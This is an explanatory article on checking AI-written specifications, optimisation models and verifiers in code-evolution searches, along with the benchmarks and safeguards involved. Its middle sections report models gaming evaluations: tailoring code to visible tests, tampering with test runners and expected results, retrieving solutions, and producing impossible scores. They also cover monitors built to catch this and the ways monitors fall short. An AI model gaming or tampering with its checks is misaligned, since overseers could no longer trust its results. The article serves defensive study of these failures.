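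Frama-C, an established tool for analysing C programs, then checks each candidate. A candidate gets one point if Frama-C can read its annotations without errors, and another if Frama-C can prove that the code meets the specification. AutoICE starts with five candidates, which the language model combines and revises for up to five generations using Frama-C's error reports. The search stops when a candidate has both points.

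This score does not compare the specification with the requirement. The prompts tell the language model to keep the two consistent, but a candidate loses no points if they differ. The search can change the specification as well as the code, so it can turn a failed proof into a successful one by weakening the specification.

One published example of such a change is harmless. The task is to find the largest number in an array, and the revision that passed added the assumption that the array contains at least one number, which is sensible because an empty array has no largest number. But assuming that the array contains exactly one number would have made the proof even easier, and the search would have rewarded it just as much.

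Luo and colleagues tested AutoICE on 68 tasks with ten language models. At best, 90.4% of its attempts ended in a successful proof, compared with 85.4% for the best alternative. They also shortened the requirements to a plain description of what the function should do, which is closer to what a user would write. On 12 of these shortened tasks, AutoICE with DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 88.3% of attempts, while a system that repeatedly revises a single candidate succeeded in 65.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rates on the same tasks were much closer, at 83.3% and 81.7%.

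All these figures count programs that met their own specifications, so a sorting program that returned an empty list could count as a success. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of the specifications matched the requirement.

In some specification languages, language models struggle even to write specifications that a tool can check. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for describing systems such as distributed databases. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the specifications passed the checking tool. None passed with the other three methods, because of technical failures such as missing modules.

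### CHECKMATE starts from a human specification

*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues, 2026) describes CHECKMATE, a component that supplies the verifier for OpenEvolve. The user, rather than a language model, provides the formal specification of a valid solution, along with a description of the problem in words, a set of example cases and the scoring functions.

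The description guides the search because the language model writes programs based on it. CHECKMATE runs each new program on the example cases and has an existing solver check the outputs against the specification. It scores the program on how many cases it solves and, depending on the problem, on its speed, memory use and solution quality. If an output is invalid, the feedback can list the constraints it breaks.

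Semmelrock and colleagues tested the system on three industrial problems that already had published specifications, one of which they extended. A specification used only for checking can be simpler than one used for solving, which often needs extra rules to make the solver fast enough.

They ran the search four times for each problem. The table shows the share of new test cases solved by the worst and best of the four resulting programs, and by a leading solver working directly from a specification.

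| Problem | Test cases | Solver | Worst evolved program | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning equipment to cabinets and rooms | 36 | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Configuring systems such as railway controls | 79 | 65% | 82% | 89% |
| Scheduling metal cutting | 36 | 61% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of test cases affects the size of these gaps. Two-thirds of the cases for the first and third problems were hard, some of them very large, and the solver had only ten minutes for each. The solver succeeded on all the easy railway cases, and the best evolved program succeeded on 93% of them. Still, the evolved programs solved many cases that the solver could not, and each search cost at most €20 in model fees.

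CHECKMATE verifies individual outputs rather than whole programs, so a program that did well in the search can still fail on a new case. But users can run the same check on every answer before relying on it, which took at most about 18 seconds per case for the best programs. AutoICE's proofs cover all permitted inputs, but only against a specification that the language model wrote itself.

The description and the specification can also disagree. If the specification omits a constraint in the description, the language model will probably respect that constraint at first. But a later program that ignores it may score higher, for example because it runs faster, and the search will keep that program.

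### Word problems for a solver

Many planning problems don't need a new program, because a standard solver can find the best answer once someone has written the problem as an optimisation model. This formulation consists of variables, constraints and an objective to minimise or maximise. Take this request:

"We have to deliver at least 100 parcels today. We have four vans, which carry 20 parcels each and cost $50, and twelve bicycles, which carry five each and cost $10. What is the cheapest plan?"

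A correct formulation is:

```
variables:   v = vans used, b = bicycles used   (whole numbers, 0 or more)
minimise:    50v + 10b
subject to:  20v + 5b >= 100     # "at least 100 parcels"
             v <= 4              # "four vans"
             b <= 12             # "twelve bicycles"
```

The solver returns two vans and twelve bicycles for $220, and no cheaper plan meets the constraints. If a language model omits the limit on bicycles, the solver returns 20 bicycles for $200. If it writes "<=" instead of ">=" in the first constraint, the cheapest plan is to deliver nothing. Both faulty formulations run without an error, and the solver reports their answers as optimal.

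*OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models get such translations right on three benchmarks whose problems and answers experts had corrected. Each model wrote a program that builds the formulation, calls the solver and prints the optimal value. The model could then revise the program up to four times after seeing the solver's output. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model found the correct optimal value.

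| Benchmark | GPT-5, first attempt | GPT-5, after revisions | GPT-OSS-20B, first attempt | GPT-OSS-20B, after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 82.7 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 71.9 |
| Mamo-Complex | 87.9 | 89.4 | 65.0 | 86.8 |
| OptMATH | 81.8 | 89.9 | 66.7 | 81.5 |

GPT-5 got between 12% and 18% of the problems wrong on the first attempt. Newer models may do better. Revision helped the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B more, partly because a solution can reveal a mistake in the formulation. In one case, a plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold, and the language model corrected the direction of an inequality.

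Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B kept making the same mistakes on training problems. It swapped inflows and outflows, left out capacity limits, and required whole numbers where the text allowed fractions. The list of errors in *OptArgus* (2026) also includes turning a strict constraint into a penalty, as would happen if "without late arrivals" became a $5 charge per late parcel.

Accuracy is much lower when many constraints interact. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a best result of 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 retail problems with hand-checked answers. The fact that a formulation runs is weak evidence that it is correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports that, on problems of this kind, the share of formulations that run can exceed the share that are correct by up to 90 percentage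 points.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The original benchmarks were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' experts found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some had wrong answers, and others had missing data or ambiguous wording. After the corrections, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90% with no change to the model. An earlier survey, *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), had put the error rate at 54% or higher for IndustryOR and 26.4% or higher for NL4Opt, a set of simpler problems.

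Such errors can also harm training. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on solutions that matched the original answers, its average accuracy fell from 68.2% to 57.9%. Training on their cleaned data raised it to 81.7%. The solutions in the two datasets were also written differently, so wrong answers may not explain the whole gap.

Even a correct answer key checks only the optimal value, as a proxy for whether the formulation is correct. Suppose the delivery company had 25 bicycles. The cheapest plan would use 20 of them and cost $200, and a formulation with no limit on bicycles would give the same result. That formulation would pass the benchmark, but it would still use 20 bicycles on a day when half of the 25 were being repaired.

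To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had experts read 30 formulations that their own trained model had written and that had matching values. All 30 were correct. This is reassuring, but a true error rate of nearly one in ten could still produce a sample of 30 with no errors.

### Finding weak and contradictory specifications

A direct way to test whether a specification is too weak is to look for a trivial program that meets it. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system that has a language model look for such programs, because a model rewarded for successful proofs may otherwise learn to weaken the specification. In the sorting example, an obvious program to try first is one that always returns an empty list.

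*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) accepts a generated condition only if it holds when a correct program runs and fails for deliberately broken versions. The first check catches contradictory requirements on the output, and the second catches weak ones. Contradictory assumptions about the input need a separate check, such as using a solver to find one input that satisfies them all.

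If nobody has a correct program, the specification can still be compared with the original request. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, does this in two steps:

1. A language model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the request.
2. Another language model compares this translation with the request and reports any difference in meaning.

For the faulty sorting specification, the translation should describe a list in increasing order without specifying which elements it contains. A model that has seen the request to "sort a list" might mistakenly add the missing condition. When Amster and colleagues showed the request to the translating model, the share of faulty specifications that claimcheck caught fell by six to nine percentage points.

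The tests of claimcheck used short textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. All 182 faulty examples had passed Dafny's own verification, but claimcheck caught 94.5% of them. It also wrongly disputed about 8% of the correct specifications. A single language model given both texts and the same list of harmless differences caught 92.3% and wrongly disputed about 14%. With the strongest model tested, a version of claimcheck did no better than a single comparison, so the extra step seems most useful with weaker models.

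Optimisation models allow a more mechanical test. Li and Hai change a number in the request and check whether the solver's result changes as it must. If they set the delivery company's bicycles to zero, its four vans can carry only 80 parcels, so the solver should find no valid plan. A formulation that lacks the bicycle limit will still return a plan that uses 20 bicycles and costs $200, which proves the formulation wrong even if nobody knows the right answer to the original request.

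A wrong scale is harder to detect. If the formulation multiplies the cost of a van by ten, for example, changing any single number still moves the total cost in the right direction. Li and Hai can catch some of these errors by swapping all the van numbers with all the bicycle numbers. The cheapest plan should still cost $220 after the swap, but the faulty formulation's answer changes from $1,120 to $600.

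Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations, whereas an earlier method that looks for unusually small responses flagged 54.9% of them. The tests detected 56.1% of the planted errors of the main types, and 40.4% of the planted errors that left the optimal value unchanged. They miss an omitted constraint if it would not have affected any of the results tried.

Avoiding false alarms depends on knowing what each number in the request means, for instance that "twelve" is a limit and "$10" a cost. Human annotations supplied this information for the 326 formulations, but in practice a language model has to extract it. Li and Hai examined flagged formulations that had the correct optimal value and found that only 23.2% of the flags came from real structural faults. They attribute much of the rest to extraction errors, most of which a further consistency check removed.

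## Checking a verifier before and during search

Li and Hai test for mistakes in a formulation that a language model has already written. Someone who has an agent write a verifier can start earlier, by checking the goal, and keep checking until the search has produced a winner.

### Restating the goal

Before the agent writes any code, it can list the requirements it has found in the goal and ask the user to correct them. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits an instruction into separately testable requirements, including what must stay unchanged and which side effects must not occur. It marks each one as covered, partially observable or unverifiable. For "cut delivery costs without late arrivals", such a list might look like this:

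| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Fuel and wages cost less per day than now | Covered |
| The company delivers every parcel | Covered |
| No parcel arrives after the promised time | Partially observable, because a simulation leaves out some traffic |
| Drivers are willing to work the new routes | Unverifiable |

The list takes a few minutes to read. It can expose a misread goal, which most later checks can't, and it shows the user what the score won't measure.

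*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an idea of how common misreadings are. The team had a language model label about 536,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. The model attributed 21% of the engineers' negative replies to misunderstanding. This doesn't prove that a list of requirements would have prevented those misunderstandings.

Users may also approve an incomplete list because, as the Qwen team points out, people often can't say what they expect until a counterexample reveals an omission. Asking "A parcel promised for 3 p.m. arrives at 4 p.m. Is it late?" will probably reveal more than asking the user to approve "No parcel arrives late".

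Once the verifier exists, a language model can check whether it matches the goal, but less reliably than it can check whether the goal is clear. The Qwen team built an agent that inspects software tasks and tested it on tasks that people had labelled. When the agent judged an instruction to be clear, it was right at least 95% of the time. When it judged that the tests matched the instruction, it was right only 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the version.

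### Good, bad and nearly correct examples

The next check is to run the verifier on results whose verdict is already known. The Qwen team does this with tasks from GitHub, each a bug that somebody has already fixed. The verifier must fail the software before the fix and pass it afterwards. If it doesn't, an agent has to revise the verifier. The check takes two runs and catches verifiers that crash, accept everything or reject everything.

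This check doesn't catch much else, and *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that the tests may still not match the instruction. Some of the tests it examined required a spelling mistake from the original programmer's code. The original repair passes such a test because it contains the same mistake, but a correct solution that spells the word properly fails. A second correct solution, written independently, could expose this problem.

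A false rejection of this kind can make a task look hard. The Qwen team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those a language model never solved than among those it usually solved. If every candidate in a search fails, the user should therefore suspect the verifier as well as the candidates.

Bad examples are most useful when they are almost right. Li and colleagues had Claude invent near misses for VeriEvolve, but they can also come from failed attempts at the real task. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of patches (changes to a program's code) for the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a software benchmark. Each pair has one patch that passed the benchmark's tests and the failed patch that came closest to passing. The failed patches passed 91% of the tests on average. Language models wrote both patches, so a reviewer can't tell them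 apart by human or machine authorship.

Real failures include mistakes that nobody would think to invent, but they need labels. DeepSWE already had trusted tests that could provide the labels. For a new goal, the user could label a handful of results from a short trial search.

### Breaking a good solution on purpose

A user who has one correct solution can make many wrong ones by damaging it in a different place each time. Each damaged version should break only one requirement, so that no other check can reject it first. For the 26 circles, the damage could be as follows:

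| Damage to a valid packing | Check that should reject it |
|---|---|
| Add a tiny 27th circle in a gap | Number of circles |
| Shift the whole packing 0.01 to the right | Right-hand edge |
| Enlarge a circle in the middle by 0.01 | Overlap |
| Replace one coordinate with "not a number" | Finite values |

If deleting a line from the verifier doesn't change the verdict on any example, none of the examples tests that line.

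This method would have exposed the missing placeholder checks in VeriEvolve's verifier for the structure_mirror task. A program that removed one of the eight placeholder files at a time would have produced eight test states, and the verifier would have wrongly accepted three of them.

Damaging solutions takes very little effort because a program can do it automatically. Sometimes a person has to decide whether a damaged version is really wrong, for example when only the final line break is missing. The method also can't reveal a misread goal. If the "correct" solution counts a parcel as late only after the promised day, the damaged versions will test the verifier against that reading, even if the user meant something else.

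### Keeping the verifier out of reach

Even a correct verifier gives unreliable scores if a candidate can change it or look up the answers. The candidate program and the agent that writes it must not be able to edit the scoring code, the expected answers or the recorded scores. The verifier should run separately from the candidate and take only its output.

The Qwen team took some of these precautions when training a model to repair software. They removed later changes from each project's history, which could contain the repair, and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. They then examined what the model did in its attempts, 60% of which passed the tests.

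| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code around how the verifier works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
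| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which the team takes as a sign that the precautions made cheating less useful. The lower pass rate could also be because the model tampered mostly when it was stuck on a hard task. Retrieving the solution still helped attempts pass, so blocking the known routes was not enough.

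The team therefore added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access and edits for known shortcuts, and lowers the reward when it finds one. An agent periodically reviews recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for models trained with and without the monitor.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
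|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut ("clean") | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut ("hacked") | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Used a flagged shortcut, whether or not they passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points while the clean rate rose by 20. Someone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

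However, the 0.6% is a lower limit on cheating, because it counts only the attempts that the monitor flagged. Training penalised the model for whatever the monitor flagged, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect.

### A second agent that looks for cheating

A different approach is to inspect the finished candidate. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) present Vesper, an evolutionary search system from the Japanese company NEC. Its coding agents can freely edit files in a copy of the project that includes the evaluation code. After the verifier has scored a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't use flagged candidates as parents, so the search can't build on them.

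Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26 circles, running each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The second agent always used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the smaller of two models.

| Model that writes candidates | Second agent | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
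| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |

In another version, where the coding agents could also search a database of earlier attempts, the second agent flagged 16.6% of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex and again none from the smaller model.

Without the second agent, GPT-5.2-Codex cheated. Its highest recorded score was over ten billion, although 26 circles could score at most 13 even if they were allowed to overlap. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more. The smaller model produced no impossible scores even when nothing checked for them, which fits this conclusion, but two models with two runs each are weak evidence.

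It's less clear that the second agent helped. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the search with GPT-5.2-Codex did better with it, but the best scores in their table are the same to five decimal places. For the runs without a second agent, they discarded every score above 3 afterwards, which any user could have the verifier do from the start. The second agent also used tokens, so the larger model produced a quarter fewer candidates. A second agent would be most useful against a hack that raises the score from 2.60 to 2.63, which no upper limit would catch.

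Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of the candidates flagged by the second agent were legitimate, or how many hacks it missed. It may have missed at least one, because Vesper's result of 2.63599 is slightly higher than the best known packing, at 2.635983. The verifier more likely tolerated tiny overlaps, as OpenEvolve's does, but Vesper may have found a new record.

### Freezing the verifier, and when to replace it

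VeriEvolve freezes its verifiers during a search because two scores are comparable only if they come from the same verifier. Freezing has no drawback at first, but it leaves every fault in the verifier in place, which gives the search more time to find them.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can stay effective as the system generating the candidates improves, because a verifier checks only a proxy for what people want. Nobody can write down everything they want. A weak generator raises its score mostly by doing better work. A stronger one has already earned most of the points available for good work, so it gains more by exploiting the places where the proxy differs from the goal. If it doesn't exploit them, its candidates all score about the same and the verifier can no longer rank them. The paper concludes that people must keep improving the verifier along with the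 generator.

The Qwen team's training runs support this for software repair. Without the monitor, the share of attempts that passed the tests stayed high late in training, but the share of clean passes dropped sharply.

The argument goes too far as a universal claim. The rules for 26 circles fully define a valid packing, so a correct verifier for them will work just as well with a better generator. This verifier only has to check one list of numbers, so it is not limited by Rice's theorem, which the paper also cites and which shows that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. The argument is strongest for goals such as "make this report more persuasive", where every score is a proxy.

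A system can freeze its verifier and still improve it if it makes changes only between comparisons. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* takes its name partly from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system develops agents that do tasks, such as writing papers, alongside evaluators that grade the results. These evaluators are themselves language-model agents. The system replaces them like this:

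1. For a set period, one frozen evaluator grades all the work.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on trusted answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject real papers.
3. At the end of the period, the best rival takes over only if it scores higher on the trusted answers than the current evaluator. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the work itself and grades it again if the search returns to it.

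The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. After S correct and F wrong verdicts, the score is

score = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given these results, and the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being above the 5% quantile. An evaluator with 45 correct verdicts out of 50 scores 0.80, while one with nine out of ten scores only 0.64, although both were right 90% of the time. The evaluator with nine correct verdicts could not replace one with 40 out of 50, which scores 0.69. The scoring therefore makes it hard for an evaluator to replace another because of a few lucky verdicts.

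Regrading is limited because each period is as long as all the earlier ones together, unless the run ends first. Even if the system regraded everything at each change, a search with 12,288 evaluations would need fewer than 25,000 extra ones, compared with about 75 million if it regraded everything after every evaluation.

### What trusted answers can and can't guarantee

In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a reviewer that never changed. The fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the paper-writing agent's test papers, whereas half of the human papers in the dataset had been rejected. The fixed reviewer agreed with 78% of the trusted decisions, while a reviewer from a search that allowed replacements agreed with 91%. Some of that gap may be luck, because the search chose its reviewers by their results on the same decisions.

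An evaluator can beat the previous one on trusted answers and still be poor. On DeepSWE, a reviewer and the benchmark's own tests both graded a coding agent's patches. The first six reviewers to replace a previous one each accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed those tests. The last replacement accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but also just 35% of the correct ones.

An extra rule may have contributed to this severity. After each replacement, the system collects the work that the old reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting it. The rule is meant to counter a bias seen in the paper experiments, where reviewers accepted machine-written papers far more readily than human ones. But the system doesn't use a trusted answer to confirm that the collected work is bad. On DeepSWE, most of the patches the early reviewers accepted had passed the tests, so a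 reviewer could earn credit for rejecting correct patches.

For papers, the rule produced a reviewer that accepted roughly 30% of both machine-written and human papers. It was 80% accurate on human papers it had not been tested on before, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same search and 88% for one from a search without replacements. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, and no human experts checked whether they were.

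Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that if the trusted answers are few, noisy or biased, the system will select evaluators that reproduce those faults.

### Hidden test data

A candidate can do well on the cases used in the search and badly on others, so the user needs to hold some back. Iacob and colleagues divide their data into three parts. The agent that edits the code can see results from the first part. The search uses the second part to choose among candidates and evaluators, but doesn't show the agent those results. Nobody uses the third part until the search is over.

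Splitting the cases at random may not be enough, because two DeepSWE tasks can come from the same software project, and a trick learned on one might help with the other. Iacob and colleagues therefore put all the tasks from a project in the same part of the split. For delivery plans, the equivalent would be to hold back whole weeks instead of individual parcels.

Holding data back leaves less for the search, and a small hidden set can't measure small gains. On the 28 tasks in the DeepSWE test set, the coding agent from the search with changing reviewers solved 23 (82.1%), and the agent from the search without them solved 21 (75.0%). The system had also found the winning agent while it was still using reviewers that accepted nearly everything. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers helped.

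Hidden cases also lose their value with use. If the user looks at the hidden results, changes the verifier and searches again, the hidden cases have begun to influence the search.

### A final check by different means

The search has had many chances to exploit the verifier's particular faults, so the final check should use a different method. It can be slow or expensive because it has to examine only a few winners.

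*Grading the Grader* (2026) checks the answers of data-analysis agents in three ways. A strict program first searches the output for the expected answer, a language model then grades more leniently, and people check short excerpts. In the test, neither automated grader accepted a wrong answer, and the language model recognised 70 of the 72 correct ones. The strict program was much more likely to miss correct answers, often because it failed to find them in the text. Better answer extraction raised the share it recognised by 60 percentage points. A program and a language model tend to fail for different reasons, so one can catch some of the other's mistakes.

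For a physical task, the final check can be a measurement. *CoEvolve* (2026) presents a system for humanoid robots that uses a language model to interpret the scene and diagnose failures. But the system accepts or rejects each step based on measurements, such as whether the load is stable and what the robot is touching.

The user could instead have another coding agent examine the winner and write fresh tests for it. The Qwen team studied such evaluator agents on 104 tasks in which language models had written whole software projects from a description. The original project's tests served as the trusted measure. Several faults kept recurring:

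- The agent read the code without running it, or wrote tests that were too few and too simple.
- It tested individual functions and missed that the project as a whole didn't work.
- It repaired the code before grading it, which hid the defects.
- It ran the tests it found in the project instead of writing its own, or made excuses for tests that failed.
- It read so much of the code that it paid too little attention to the relevant parts.

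The team added instructions against these faults one set at a time. The agent picked the best of up to four versions of a project in 57.9% of cases with the first set and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth set, with even more detailed rules, lowered this to 59.6%. The average loss from wrong choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, did not fall between the first set (0.086) and the fourth (0.089).

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, helped more, picking the best version in 70.4% of cases with an average loss of 0.052. But the projects it passed scored an average of only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. Newer models may be better, but a pass from such an agent is a poor substitute for running trusted tests.

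### When the reviewer shares the mistake

Several of these safeguards use one language model to check another's work, but the reviewer can also make mistakes. Adding another reviewer helps only with mistakes that the reviewers don't share.

Suppose a verifier has wrongly accepted 100 candidates, 50 because of slips in its code and 50 because the model that wrote it misread the goal. A reviewing model that catches 80% of the slips but shares the misreading leaves 60 wrong candidates. A second reviewer like it leaves 52, and adding more can't bring the number below 50. A reviewer from another company might share fewer of the mistakes, but an ambiguous word can mislead both models in the same way.

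The chain of reviewers has to end with something that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the goal. Most of the safeguards can provide this, but only if the user sets them up correctly.

| Safeguard | Brings in independent information if | Repeats the model's opinion if |
|---|---|---|
| Restated goal | The user answers questions about specific cases | Another model approves the list |
| Good, bad and nearly correct examples | People or trusted tests label them | The model that wrote the verifier labels them |
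| Broken solutions | Someone has confirmed the original solution | The model also wrote the original, and nobody checked it |
| Search for cheating | It relies on facts, such as a maximum possible score | A model only reads the code and gives a verdict |
| Replacing the verifier | The new one does better on trusted answers | The new one only agrees better with other models |
| Hidden test data | The answers come from records or measurements | The model wrote the hidden cases too |
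| Final check | It measures the result or uses existing tests | A similar model grades the result |

The table omits freezing the verifier and keeping it out of reach because these steps add no information about the goal and protect the verifier equally well whether it is good or bad.

A model's opinion can still be useful because it catches slips, which are common. But when a new goal has no tests, records or measurements, the only independent information is what the user wants. A reviewing model is then most useful for finding borderline cases and asking the user to decide them.
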